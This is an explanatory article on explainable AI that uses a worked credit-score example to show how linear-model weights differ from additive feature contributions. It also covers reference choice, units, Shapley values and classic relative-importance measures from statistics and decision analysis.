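# Feature importance as model weights and feature attribution as additive contributions: how the two notions are related

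## The two notions and one worked example

Feature importance and feature attribution both describe which inputs matter to a machine learning model by giving each input a number. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make predictive models understandable to people. The two main kinds of number are weights, which set how strongly the model responds when an input changes, and contributions, which are each input's share in one particular prediction. Writers call both "importance", although they have different units, can have opposite signs and can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

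People want such numbers for different reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) lists patients and clients who deserve a justification, doctors and judges who need to know how far to trust a system, and developers looking for faults. An answer that suits one group may be useless to another. For example, a developer may want to know how the model behaves across all cases, while a client wants to know why it produced her result.

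### A credit score

A model, for present purposes, is a rule that takes in some numbers and returns one number. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants like this, with higher scores being better:

score = 200 + 3 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments

The model's features are income and missed payments, and its prediction is an applicant's score. The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Those fixed numbers, 3 and −40, are the weights (statisticians call them coefficients). The 200 is a constant added to every applicant's score.

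One applicant has an income of 50 and no missed payments, so her score is 200 + 150 − 0 = 350. We need a comparison to judge whether that is high. The average applicant has an income of 40 and one missed payment, and scores 200 + 120 − 40 = 280. The first applicant's score is therefore 70 points above the average.

The average applicant is the reference here, meaning the input against which we compare a prediction. Many papers call it the baseline. Several choices are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists an input of all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, and references suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image.

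According to the same survey, a user of such a model asks, "which features mattered, and by how much?" This question has two good answers for the applicant with 350 points.

The first notion measures a feature's importance by its weight in the model. Another thousand of income raises the score by 3 points, and another missed payment lowers it by 40, whoever the applicant is. Missed payments therefore seem to matter more, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks because one weight is in points per thousand of income and the other is in points per missed payment.

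The second answer divides the 70-point gap between income and missed payments. We start from the average applicant, who scores 280, and change one feature at a time. Raising income from 40 to 50 adds 30 points, which brings the score to 310. Removing the missed payment adds another 40, which brings it to 350. The order of the changes doesn't affect these amounts, because in this model the effect of income does not depend on the payment record. The amounts are the two features' contributions. Each equals the feature's weight times the applicant's value minus the average value, and they add up to the full 70 points.

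| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 3 | 50 | 40 | +10 | +30 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +40 |
| Score | | 350 | 280 | | +70 |

A feature attribution method gives each feature a score for one prediction. It is additive if the scores sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction, as +30 and +40 do here.

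The bottom feature in the table, missed payments, has a negative weight but a positive contribution. This is because missed payments lower scores, and this applicant has one fewer than the average applicant. If the lender's website showed her "missed payments: −40" under the heading "what mattered in your score", she would reasonably conclude that her payment record had lowered her score by 40 points. In fact, she has never missed a payment, which puts her 40 points ahead of the average applicant on this feature.

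### Local and global

A second applicant has an income of 60 and one missed payment. He scores 200 + 180 − 40 = 340, which is 60 points above the average. His income contributes all 60 points, and his payment record contributes nothing because it is the same as the reference's. The weights are the same for both applicants, so missed payments still rank first by size of weight, but income now ranks first by contribution.

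Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, draw the same contrast for linear models in general. They note that an analysis using only the weights gives every input the same explanation, whereas contributions give each input its own. In the usual terms, which they also use, a global explanation concerns the model's overall strategy and a local explanation concerns its reasoning on one specific input. In the credit score example, the weights give a global explanation and the contributions give a local one.

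Outside simple models, "weight" and "global" do not mean the same thing. If a model's response to income is steeper for poor applicants than for rich ones, no single number describes that response, and one can at best give a local weight that holds near a particular applicant. Camburu also points out that explanations of single predictions can be the starting point for a global one. For example, averaging the size of the income contribution over thousands of applicants gives a global score built entirely from contributions.

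*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses "local" and "global" differently. It calls an attribution "local" if it is the function's sensitivity to a feature, and "global" if it is that sensitivity multiplied by the input or by the input's difference from a reference. In this sense, the credit score's weights are local and its contributions are global, whereas Letzgus and colleagues would call the weights global and the contributions local. Their sense is the one to assume unless a paper defines the terms otherwise.

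### What writers mean by "importance"

Teaching material often uses the terms for feature importance and attribution interchangeably. A University of Washington lecture slide on highlighting the parts of an input that were important for a prediction lists "attribution", "importance", "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for the result. This can cause confusion because the terms are used for more than one quantity.

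But definitions of importance differ. *Understanding the Prediction Mechanism of Sentiments by XAI Visualization* (So, 2020), a study of hotel reviews, defines feature importance as a feature's "global relevance for generating the prediction in the trained model". For a linear model, according to the paper, this corresponds to the normalised regression coefficient, which is a rescaled weight. Camburu describes explanations that give each feature a weight which "represents the importance (also called contribution)" of that feature for a single prediction. In the additive kind, these weights sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. For the credit model, So's importance scores would be rescaled versions of 3 and −40, while the values Camburu calls weights would be 30 and 40.

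Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say in their textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that a linear model's coefficient gives a feature's "relative contribution", which would make 3 and −40 the contributions. They later give both the coefficient and the coefficient times the feature's value for the same feature, and conclude that the distinction disappears for linear models. This is partly right, because they are discussing whether to test a model with tiny changes to the input or by switching features off altogether, and in a linear model the response per unit is the same either way. But the two quantities still differ, since for the first applicant's income the coefficient is 3 and the coefficient times the value is 150.

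Even the term "importance weight" has been used for both notions. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) has its own credit-scoring example, with an "importance-weight explanation" in which each weight is a contribution, the impact on the prediction that the method attributes to a feature. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) uses "importance weight" for the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to a hidden unit, one of the network's internal nodes. This gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the unit's value changes, so it is a weight in the same sense as the credit score's 3 and −40, though it holds only locally.

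The term "attribution" is ambiguous too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found "no consensus on the definition". They looked at saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its contribution to the prediction, and listed what researchers had taken "contribution" to mean: sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values (a way of sharing out a total that comes from game theory) and the activations of filters inside the network. The list includes both notions, since sensitivity is similar to a weight and Shapley values are contributions. They seem right that each method computes some mathematical property of the model, which people then read as "feature importance", and that this reading needs a justification.

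The definitions are often circular as well. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define a local attribution as the "estimated importance" of each feature for one prediction. They also observe that earlier test datasets were built from functions with known weights, and that reading those weights as feature importance gives only a global notion, so they use "importance" for both the local and the global quantity. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, start from contributions and take them to indicate "how important each input feature is in a decision". In both papers, the word works tolerably as a general term if the reader checks which quantity it refers to.

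Feature importance has more senses than weights and contributions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes them by what would make a feature irrelevant. A feature might have no statistical association with the outcome, add no information to what the other features already carry, or not improve predictive accuracy. It might also leave the model's output unchanged or have no causal effect on the outcome. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses but not in another, and the paper does not treat any one of them as the correct definition. Weights and contributions both describe the model's output, so neither shows whether missed payments cause defaults or whether the lender could predict defaults just as well without using missed payments.

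In the credit example, the second applicant's payment record contributed zero, but it is still relevant to the model's output by their definitions. In their strictest sense, a feature is irrelevant only if the output does not depend on it anywhere, and the score drops by 40 with every missed payment. The payment record also fails their weakest test for irrelevance, which requires only a zero slope at one input. A contribution of zero means either that the applicant matches the reference on that feature or that the model ignores the feature, and we cannot tell which from the zero alone.

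In *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020) write that practitioners "routinely conflate" importance with impact, and that businesses and doctors can draw wrong conclusions as a result. They regard importance as a tool for discarding weak predictors, and impact as the isolated effect of a variable on the outcome. Their "impact" is a third notion, since they want to compute it from the data without going through a fitted model. The mistake resembles the one on the lender's website, where someone computes one quantity and someone else reads it as another.

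### Similar cases, and three questions

Some explanations do not score features at all. In case-based reasoning, a system makes or explains a prediction by retrieving similar past cases and reusing their outcomes. A lender without a formula might find the three past applicants most like the new one, average their scores, and show her their details as the explanation. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) counts this as a natural form of evidence, since the retrieved neighbours are the data points that drive the prediction. The system still uses weights to judge similarity, for example to set how much a difference in income matters relative to a difference in missed payments. These similarity weights affect which cases the system retrieves, but they do not multiply anything in the score. The contributions come from cases rather than features. In a plain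 average of three, each past applicant's score counts for a third of the prediction. It is harder to determine how the new applicant's own income affected the result. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) describes the distance-based reasoning as easy to understand, but says that finding the most influential features is "not as simple".

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) used both notions in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*. They predicted aircraft take-off delays with a case-based model, taking its similarity weights from the importance scores of an ensemble of decision trees. They then used the case-based model as a benchmark for SHAP and LIME, two popular additive attribution methods, applied to the tree ensemble. Their results gave them no grounds for declaring any of the attributions valid, and they ended with questions for others to answer.

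One question is whether weights are related to contributions. In the credit score they are, since the contribution of +30 is the weight of 3 times a difference of 10. Most models in use have no fixed weight to multiply, so the relation is harder to work out for them.

They also asked whether the examples that a case-based system retrieves can support the contributions that an attribution method computes. Three similar applicants with scores near 350 make a score of 350 believable, but it is much less clear that they support attributing 30 points to income and 40 to missed payments rather than 60 and 10.

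Any definition of attribution precise enough for numbers shown to users has to specify the reference, because changing the reference can change the attributions even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the lender replaces the average applicant with a reference who has no income and no missed payments. The first applicant's score is still 350 and the weights are still 3 and −40, but the reference now scores 200, so the gap is 150 points, all of it attributed to income. Her clean payment record contributed 40 points when the reference was the average applicant, but now contributes zero.

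## How a weight becomes a contribution in a linear model

The contributions of +30 and +40 come from one subtraction, and it works for a linear model with any number of features. Write the prediction as a constant plus one term per feature:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is the constant, each x is a feature's value and each w is that feature's weight. The reference has its own values, r₁ to rₙ, and its prediction has the same form:

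reference prediction = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

When we subtract the second line from the first, the constant cancels and the terms pair up by feature:

prediction − reference prediction = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + w₂(x₂ − r₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − rₙ)

Each term on the right is one feature's contribution, which equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. The contributions therefore sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction.

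Other splits, such as 35 and 35, also add up to 70 points, but we prefer 30 and 40 because we get those numbers whichever feature we change first. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features, therefore give the same split. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for linear models with independent features. Adding a feature changes the expected prediction by weight × (value − mean), whichever features came before it, so the average over all orders is also weight × (value − mean). The proof needs independence because the paper replaces missing features with their expected values given the known ones. If high earners tend to miss fewer payments, learning an applicant's income also changes the payment record we expect of her, and income's contribution then includes some of the effect of that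 change. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same linear formula and calls the summing property "efficiency".

These papers use the average prediction over a population as the reference. For a linear model, this equals the prediction for an imaginary applicant with average feature values, because the average of 3 × income is 3 × the average income. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of explanation methods, accordingly describes a contribution as a feature's effect minus its average effect.

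### Changing the units

Suppose the lender starts recording income in hundreds of thousands instead of thousands. One unit is now a hundred times as much money, so the weight on income has to rise from 3 to 300. It is now larger than the weight on payment record, which is still 40. But the applicant's income is now 0.5 and the average is 0.4, so income still contributes 300 × 0.1 = 30 points, and her payment record still contributes 40. In general, making the unit c times larger makes the weight c times larger and the difference from the average c times smaller, so their product, the contribution, doesn't change.

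In real data too, the feature with the largest weight can have the smallest contributions. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, predicts the horsepower of cars from top speed in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres. The weights are 2.466, −13.13 and 0.063 respectively. Measured relative to the average car, the contributions have a standard deviation of 91.8 horsepower for displacement, 68.4 for top speed and 5.8 for length, which reverses the order of the weights in absolute value. The order reverses because of the units. Car lengths have a standard deviation of less than half a metre, while a cubic centimetre is tiny compared with the differences between engines.

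SHAP's documentation page *Explaining a model that uses standardized features* makes use of this. It computes contributions for a model trained on rescaled features, then restores the original feature values for display without changing the contributions.

Contributions depend on the units of the prediction, which matters for models that predict probabilities. Logistic regression adds up its terms as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and then converts the total to a probability. For one hypothetical loan application, Rousseeuw reports contributions that include +1.03 for the loan's purpose and −0.47 for its duration. All seven contributions sum to +1.13. Added to the average of 0.96, this gives 2.09, or a success probability of 89%. Because the contributions are additive in log-odds, a bank that told the client her loan's purpose contributed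 +1.03 would also need to explain how that affects the probability.

### Changing the reference

If the lender instead compares the applicant with the average approved applicant, who has an income of 60, no missed payments and a score of 380, her score of 350 is 30 points lower. Her income contributes 3 × (50 − 60) = −30 and her payment record contributes −40 × (0 − 0) = 0. The weights are still 3 and −40, but her income now counts against her instead of in her favour, and her clean record, which made the larger contribution in the previous comparison, contributes nothing.

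| Reference | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Reference score | Income contributes | Payment record contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 40 | 1 | 280 | +30 | +40 |
| Average approved applicant | 60 | 0 | 380 | −30 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 200 | +150 | 0 |
| Lowest values on file | 10 | 5 | 30 | +120 | +200 |

The last row assumes that the lowest income on file is 10 and the worst record has five missed payments. This row resembles a nomogram, a chart for working out a prediction by hand, which starts each feature's scale at the value that adds least to the prediction. Contributions are then never negative, which makes them easier to add on paper, but Rousseeuw finds the result hard to interpret.

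All four rows are arithmetically correct, but each is the answer to a different question. A rejected applicant probably cares more about the second row than the first. In *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+*, Tang, Levina and Zhu (2026) use the training average as the reference for their model's contributions and acknowledge that many other choices are possible.

In a linear model, changing the reference shifts every applicant's contribution from a given feature by the same amount, so the difference between two applicants' contributions stays the same. The second applicant, with an income of 60, gets +60 from income against the average applicant and 0 against the average approved one. In both cases, his contribution from income is 30 points higher than the first applicant's.

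### Value times weight

Some explanations multiply each weight by the feature's value without choosing a reference. The unstated reference is then a case with zero for every feature, as in the all-zeros row of the table, which gives 150 for the first applicant's income and 0 for her payment record. In *Do Linear Models Create Good Explanations?*, Molnar objects that a case with zero for every numerical feature is usually artificial and unlikely to occur in the data. Subtracting the mean from each feature first makes the average case the reference. That case may not exist either, but it is more meaningful.

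The difference can change how an explanation reads. In *Explain Individual Predictions*, Molnar looks at a day in early 2011 for which a linear model predicts 1,571 bicycle rentals, against an average of 4,504. The temperature was 2 degrees and its weight is positive, so their product is a small positive number. Taken alone, this suggests that the temperature raised the prediction slightly. Molnar plots the product against those for all the other days, where it is clearly low, and concludes that the cold is one reason for the low prediction. The centred formula gives a negative contribution without needing the plot.

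Mucsányi and colleagues also object that value times weight always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. If the features are pixel brightnesses and black is 0, no black pixel can receive credit. They respond by separating attribution from importance. The black pixel's term added nothing to this prediction, but the pixel may still be important, and its weight is a better measure of that importance, provided the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

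This seems right, but it depends on how the data are coded. A feature gets no credit when its value matches the reference, and with value times weight, the reference is whatever is coded as 0. Suppose we record darkness instead of brightness, so that black is 1 and white is 0. A weight of −0.5 on brightness becomes +0.5 on darkness, and the constant falls by 0.5 to compensate. The model makes the same predictions as before, but now the black pixel contributes 0.5 and the white one always contributes 0.

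In a linear model, the contribution of a zero-valued feature depends on the reference. The applicant's clean record is worth 0 or 40 points, and neither number is more correct until the comparison is specified. The textbook, however, treats zero as the true contribution of such a feature, and contrasts this with neural networks. When a method compares a photograph of a black camera with an all-black image, it gives the camera's black pixels a contribution of zero, although they almost surely helped the network to recognise a camera. The linear case is similar, because its zero also depends on the reference.

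### From a contribution back to a weight

A feature's contribution depends on its weight, its value and the reference value it is compared with. Even if we know that each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, we can't tell how a particular applicant's record affected her score without knowing how many payments she missed and the reference number.

We can also recover a weight by dividing a feature's contribution by the difference between its value and the reference value. The first applicant's income contributed 30 points over a difference of 10, so the weight is 3. If we don't know the reference value, we can compare two applicants. Their income contributions differ by 30 and their incomes by 10, which again gives 3. This fails when the feature's value equals the reference value, as with the second applicant's payment record, because the contribution is then zero whatever the weight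 is.

A lender that shows contributions to enough customers has therefore more or less published its weights. Rousseeuw warns that people can game a public formula. In his German credit data, the predicted success probability of a young man's application rises from 48% to 89% if he gives a used car as the purpose, shortens the loan and has his mother fill in the form.

A feature's weight and its contribution are sometimes the same number. This happens most often with a yes/no feature, coded 1 or 0, that is 1 for the case being explained and 0 for the reference. In Rousseeuw's model of fuel consumption, the weight on petrol is 0.008, so replacing a diesel engine with a petrol engine raises the prediction by 0.008 gallons per mile. That is also the contribution of petrol when the reference is a diesel car. If the reference were the average car instead, and seven cars in ten ran on petrol, the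 contribution would be +0.0024 for a petrol car and −0.0056 for a diesel car, which still differ by 0.008.

LIME, which explains a complex model by fitting a simple linear one near a single input, also relies on weights being equal to contributions. In the version for images that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, the features are patches of the picture, coded 1 when visible and 0 when greyed out. Every patch is visible in the picture being explained, so each patch's weight in the fitted model is also its contribution relative to a fully grey picture.

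A feature's weight and contribution are also equal when its value is exactly one unit above the reference, or when its weight is zero. When the value is one unit below the reference, they have the same size but opposite signs, which is why the first applicant's payment record has a weight of −40 and a contribution of +40.

### Averaging over many applicants

In a linear model, the global score that comes from averaging the sizes of many applicants' contributions has a simple form. We have to ignore the signs, since with the average applicant as reference the signed contributions cancel to zero. The weight is the same for everyone, so it comes out of the average:

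average size of contribution = |weight| × average distance from the reference

Suppose income differs from its mean by 15 thousand on average, and the number of missed payments differs from its mean by 0.8 on average. The average size of the contribution is then 3 × 15 = 45 points for income and 40 × 0.8 = 32 points for missed payments. Income ranks first by this measure, although its weight is 3 and the weight for missed payments is 40.

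This score depends on both the model and the population. If the lender used the same formula in a town where incomes were only 8 thousand from the mean, income would score 24 and drop to second place.

Centring the values first also matters. Without centring, the average of value times weight would be 3 × 40 = 120 for income and 40 × 1 = 40 for missed payments, and the 120 would mostly reflect that everyone has an income. A feature with the same large value for every applicant would get a high score even though it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

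Rousseeuw uses the standard deviation of the contributions instead of their average size. For a numerical feature, this equals the absolute value of the standardised coefficient, which is the weight the feature gets after it is divided by its standard deviation. This also works for features that have no single weight. A car's type of drive (front, rear or four-wheel) enters the fuel model as two yes/no features, each with its own weight, and it isn't obvious how to standardise and combine them. But their contributions add up to one number per car, and the standard deviation of that number is 0.0014 gallons per mile, the smallest of the four features. The car's weight in kilograms has the largest standard deviation, 0.0045, even though its coefficient is only 0.00001.

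### Curves instead of weights

The same subtraction works for any model whose prediction is a constant plus one separate term per feature, even if the terms are curves. Statisticians call this an additive model. A feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the reference value.

Suppose income adds 3 points per thousand up to 40 thousand and 1 point per thousand after that. Compared with the average applicant, an income of 50 thousand contributes +10 and an income of 30 thousand contributes −30. The contributions still sum to the gap between the applicant's score and the average applicant's score, but the model no longer has a single weight for income.

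With curves, a contribution also depends on whether the reference is the average applicant or the average prediction. If half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 60, the average income is 40, where the curve's height is 120. The heights at 20 and 60 are 60 and 140, which average 100. For someone who earns 40, income therefore contributes 0 relative to the average applicant and +20 relative to the average prediction.

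*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves that Shapley values recover the curves of such a model exactly, even when features are strongly dependent, as long as the method fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. A plot of many applicants' income contributions against their incomes therefore shows the model's curve for income, shifted up or down by the choice of reference.

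Additive models leave out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, built a model that allows interactions and still reports one global weight per feature along with corrections for each case. They rescale every feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then predict with

prediction = b + the sum over features of w × x × (1 + g)

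where g is a correction that a neural network computes from all the other features. The design forces g to be zero when those features are at their means. For an otherwise average case, one more unit of a feature therefore changes the prediction by exactly w, as in a linear model. The prediction for the fully average case is b, so the terms for any other case sum to its prediction minus that reference prediction, and we can read them as contributions.

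In the toy example, the first two features have weights of 3 and −3, and the model recovers both. When both features are one unit above their means, the formula that generates the data gives contributions of about +6 and −0.3. If the second feature is instead one unit below its mean, the first contributes almost nothing, although it is still above its mean and its weight is still 3. When features interact, a feature can therefore contribute zero even if it differs from the reference and has a large weight.

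Xu and colleagues describe the model's limits. A feature's correction cannot depend on the feature itself, so the model can't learn a bend like the one in the income curve unless someone adds a transformed copy of income as a feature. The split between features is also less well determined than in a linear model. Suppose two features both have non-zero weights and the prediction also depends on their product. Either feature's correction could include that joint effect, so the same predictions could come with different contributions.

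## When a weight can be read as a feature's importance

Turning a weight into a contribution requires the feature's value and a reference value, but people often want to rank features by their weights alone. Statisticians argued about whether this makes sense long before machine learning researchers did. In *Interpreting and Using Regression* (1982), Christopher Achen distinguished three senses in which a variable can be important in a linear regression.

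### Achen's three senses

*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) gives formulas for three kinds of importance. Theoretical importance is the feature's coefficient, the effect of one more unit of the feature while the other features stay fixed. Level importance is the coefficient times the feature's mean. Dispersion importance is the standardised coefficient, which here means the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation, divided by the outcome's standard deviation.

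To compute all three for the credit score, suppose that income has a standard deviation of 20 thousand across applicants, missed payments have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the score is then √(60² + 40²), or about 72 points.

| Sense | Calculation | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | weight | 3 | −40 |
| Level | weight × mean | +120 | −40 |
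| Dispersion | weight × standard deviation ÷ 72 | +0.83 | −0.55 |

Missed payments rank first in the top row, and income ranks first in the other two. The values in the middle row are also the average applicant's contributions, measured from the all-zeros reference.

Achen accepted the raw coefficient as a measure of theoretical importance only where the features have a natural scale. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, shows why with an invented model of visits to the doctor. Each weekly apple lowers the yearly number of visits by 1.5 and each weekly orange lowers it by 0.25, so someone who can afford only one piece of fruit should probably take the apple. But if apples cost 50 cents and oranges cost 5 cents, a dollar buys two apples, which prevent 3 visits, or twenty oranges, which prevent 5. Both comparisons work because they have a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar.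 King then adds the patient's opinion of doctors, on a scale from 1 to 10, with a weight of 2. Apples and opinions have no common unit, so the larger weight doesn't show that opinion is more important than apples.

King argues that standardising, which puts every feature in standard deviations, adds no information and mixes a feature's effect with its spread. He fits a line to three data points and gets a standardised coefficient of 0.50. When he adds a fourth point, which lies exactly on the line but far from the others, the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98 while the raw coefficient stays at 0.25.

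I think King is right that a standardised coefficient doesn't describe only the model. The objection is weaker if we want to know what separates these particular applicants from one another, because the answer then depends on how much they vary. In the earlier example of a town where incomes vary less, payment records really do more to separate people. King also accepts that standard deviations may be the more natural unit for some psychological scales.

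A large majority of the economists surveyed in *Beyond the Stars* (Sterck, 2016) took a variable's importance to be its contribution to deviations in the level of the outcome. The respondents were also likely to misinterpret standardised coefficients, whose total can be well above 1. In the credit example the two sizes add up to 1.38, so 0.83 does not mean "83% of the score". Sterck rescales the coefficients so that they and the unexplained part add up to 100%. When he applied this to the long-run causes of economic development, no factor accounted for more than 11% of the deviations in log GDP per head.

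### Weights need ranges

Decision analysts have the same problem, except that they usually ask people for the weights instead of estimating them from data. In multiattribute utility theory, a method for scoring options that differ in several respects, the analyst can rate each option on each attribute from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, multiply each rating by the attribute's weight, and add up the results. An attribute's weight is therefore the value of going from its worst outcome to its best, and it has to grow when the gap between those outcomes grows.

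We can rewrite the credit score this way. If incomes on file run from 10 to 110 thousand, income can change the score by up to 300 points. Missed payments run from zero to five and can change it by up to 200 points, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose next year's applicants all earn between 30 and 80 thousand. Income can now change the score by only 150 points, and the weights become 0.43 and 0.57, although each extra thousand of income still adds 3 points. "Income matters more than payment record" is therefore true of the first group but false of the second, so the claim has no definite meaning until we specify the ranges.

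People make such statements anyway, and they adjust them too little when the ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that subjects changed their weights by less than the theory requires. On an index where 1.0 is the correct adjustment, their subjects averaged 0.34. Weights based on an intuitive range were no better, which counts against the defense that subjects had some typical range in mind. The bias was smaller with a regression procedure than when subjects stated ratios directly.

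Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found that the weights had negligible sensitivity to the range. Directly stated importance weights also did not respond to the range in the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. In 1992, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney called this kind of insensitivity "the most common critical mistake."

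### Correlated features

Suppose that high earners tend to miss fewer payments, with a correlation of −0.5. The lender's weights are still 3 and −40, but a linear model of the score fitted on income alone gives income a weight of 4. The extra point per thousand arises because higher income partly stands in for fewer missed payments. A model fitted on missed payments alone gives them a weight of −70. A fitted weight describes a feature's effect given the other features in the model, so it can change when someone adds or drops one of them.

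The correlation also makes it harder to divide up the variance of the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation. Without correlation, the variance is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200, with one term for each feature. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 7,600. The additional 2,400 arises because people with low incomes also tend to have more missed payments, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two features.

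Suppose we add the features to the model one at a time and credit each with the variance it newly explains. The result depends heavily on which comes first:

| Method | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income enters first | 6,400 (84%) | 1,200 (16%) |
| Missed payments enter first | 2,700 (36%) | 4,900 (64%) |
| Plain average of the two orders | 4,550 (60%) | 3,050 (40%) |
| Weighted average of the two orders | 5,262 (69%) | 2,338 (31%) |

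Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the plain average over all orders in 1980. It is a Shapley value, but it divides up the variance explained across a population, whereas an additive attribution divides up one applicant's distance from the reference. Barry Feldman later proposed the weighted average because he wanted any feature with a coefficient of zero to receive a share of zero.

Dominance analysis uses the plain average too, but also compares the features in pairs. One feature completely dominates another if it adds more explained variance whichever other features are already in the model. Here, income completely dominates missed payments, because it explains 6,400 alone and missed payments explain 4,900. *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* uses simulations to compare dominance analysis with four other indices, including squared correlations and squared standardised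 coefficients, and describes it as an improvement on the traditional ones.

With many features there are too many orders to try, but Johnson's relative weights give an approximation that takes less computation. The method replaces the features with the closest possible set of uncorrelated variables, measures how much each variable explains, and divides these amounts among the original features according to how strongly each feature is related to each variable. For two features this gives exactly the plain average, so the credit example again gives 4,550 and 3,050.

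Johnson and LeBreton argued in a 2004 review that a reasonable measure of importance has to reflect both what a feature explains alone and what it adds to the others. Grömping treats this as one of several competing requirements. A feature that doesn't improve prediction once we have the others may still matter as a cause.

In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping makes the causal point with two diagrams that imply the same regression. Suppose, to adapt her argument, that schooling affects people's scores only by raising their incomes and helping them avoid missed payments. Its coefficient is zero in a model that also includes income and missed payments, yet more schooling would raise scores. If income instead determined a fourth feature with no effects of its own, such as the price of the applicant's watch, that feature's coefficient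 would also be zero, but we would be right to call it unimportant. We can't tell from the regression output which case we are in.

Grömping compares the measures on real data from 182 Swiss provinces, predicting a fertility index from five features, including education, army examination results and infant mortality. Apart from the split that depends on order of entry, all the measures rank education first and most rank examination results second, but the sizes of the shares vary widely. She concludes that there will never be an agreed way to divide importance among correlated features, and she recommends the better measures only for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. Her caution seems justified. The shares also have no sign and aren't specific to any applicant, so they couldn't replace contributions even if everyone agreed on them.

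### A feature that is only noise

Correlation can also give a large weight to a feature that has no relation at all to what the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, show this with two features. With one sign flipped to make it easier to follow, their simpler example is:

first feature = target + noise

second feature = noise

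The noise is independent of the target. The best linear model subtracts the second feature from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, and recovers the target perfectly. The second feature is a suppressor, a variable that improves predictions but isn't predictive on its own. Haufe and colleagues suggest a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for them.

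Let the target be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. If the target is +1 and the noise is 3, the features are 4 and 3. Their contributions relative to the average case, where both features are 0, are +4 and −3, which sum to the prediction of 1. If the noise is −3 instead, the contributions are −2 and +3. The target and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the suppressor's contribution changes sign, and its size is always three times that of the prediction.

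The weight is even less informative in the paper's other example, which makes a small change so that the second feature is only correlated with the noise in the first. The ratio of the second weight to the first is −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each feature. Measuring the second feature in larger units shrinks s₂, so we can make the second feature's weight as large as we like compared with the first.

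Methods for measuring the importance of correlated features disagree about suppressors. In the simpler example, the first feature explains 10% of the target's variance if it enters the model first, and the suppressor then explains the other 90%. The suppressor explains nothing if it enters first, so averaging over the two orders gives it 45%. Multiplying each feature's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the target instead gives the suppressor zero and the first feature 100%. Grömping rejects this product measure because its shares can be negative, though Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018) argue that her criticisms contain several flaws.

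Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to avoid crediting suppressors. This requirement is usually called the statistical association property, and a method has it if every feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. They cite proofs and simulations in which SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients (a method that adds up slopes between the reference and the input) lack this property. Using a simple model doesn't avoid the problem, since it arises even in the linear model here. A method called Pattern does have the property. It replaces each weight with a measure of how the feature varies together with the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor because the output equals the target. However, existing methods of this kind either don't apply to non-linear models or perform poorly on non-linear data.

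If a method has the property, a non-zero score means that the feature carries some information about the target in the data, which would be useful to a scientist looking for new risk factors. The score doesn't show that the feature is a cause or that the model responds to it. A watermark that happens to appear on most pictures of one class is associated with that class without causing it, and a method that ignored the model and reported each feature's correlation with the target would still have the property.

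The requirement can also be too strict if we test features one at a time. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses comes up heads. Neither toss by itself is associated with the target, so neither could receive credit, even though the two together determine it.

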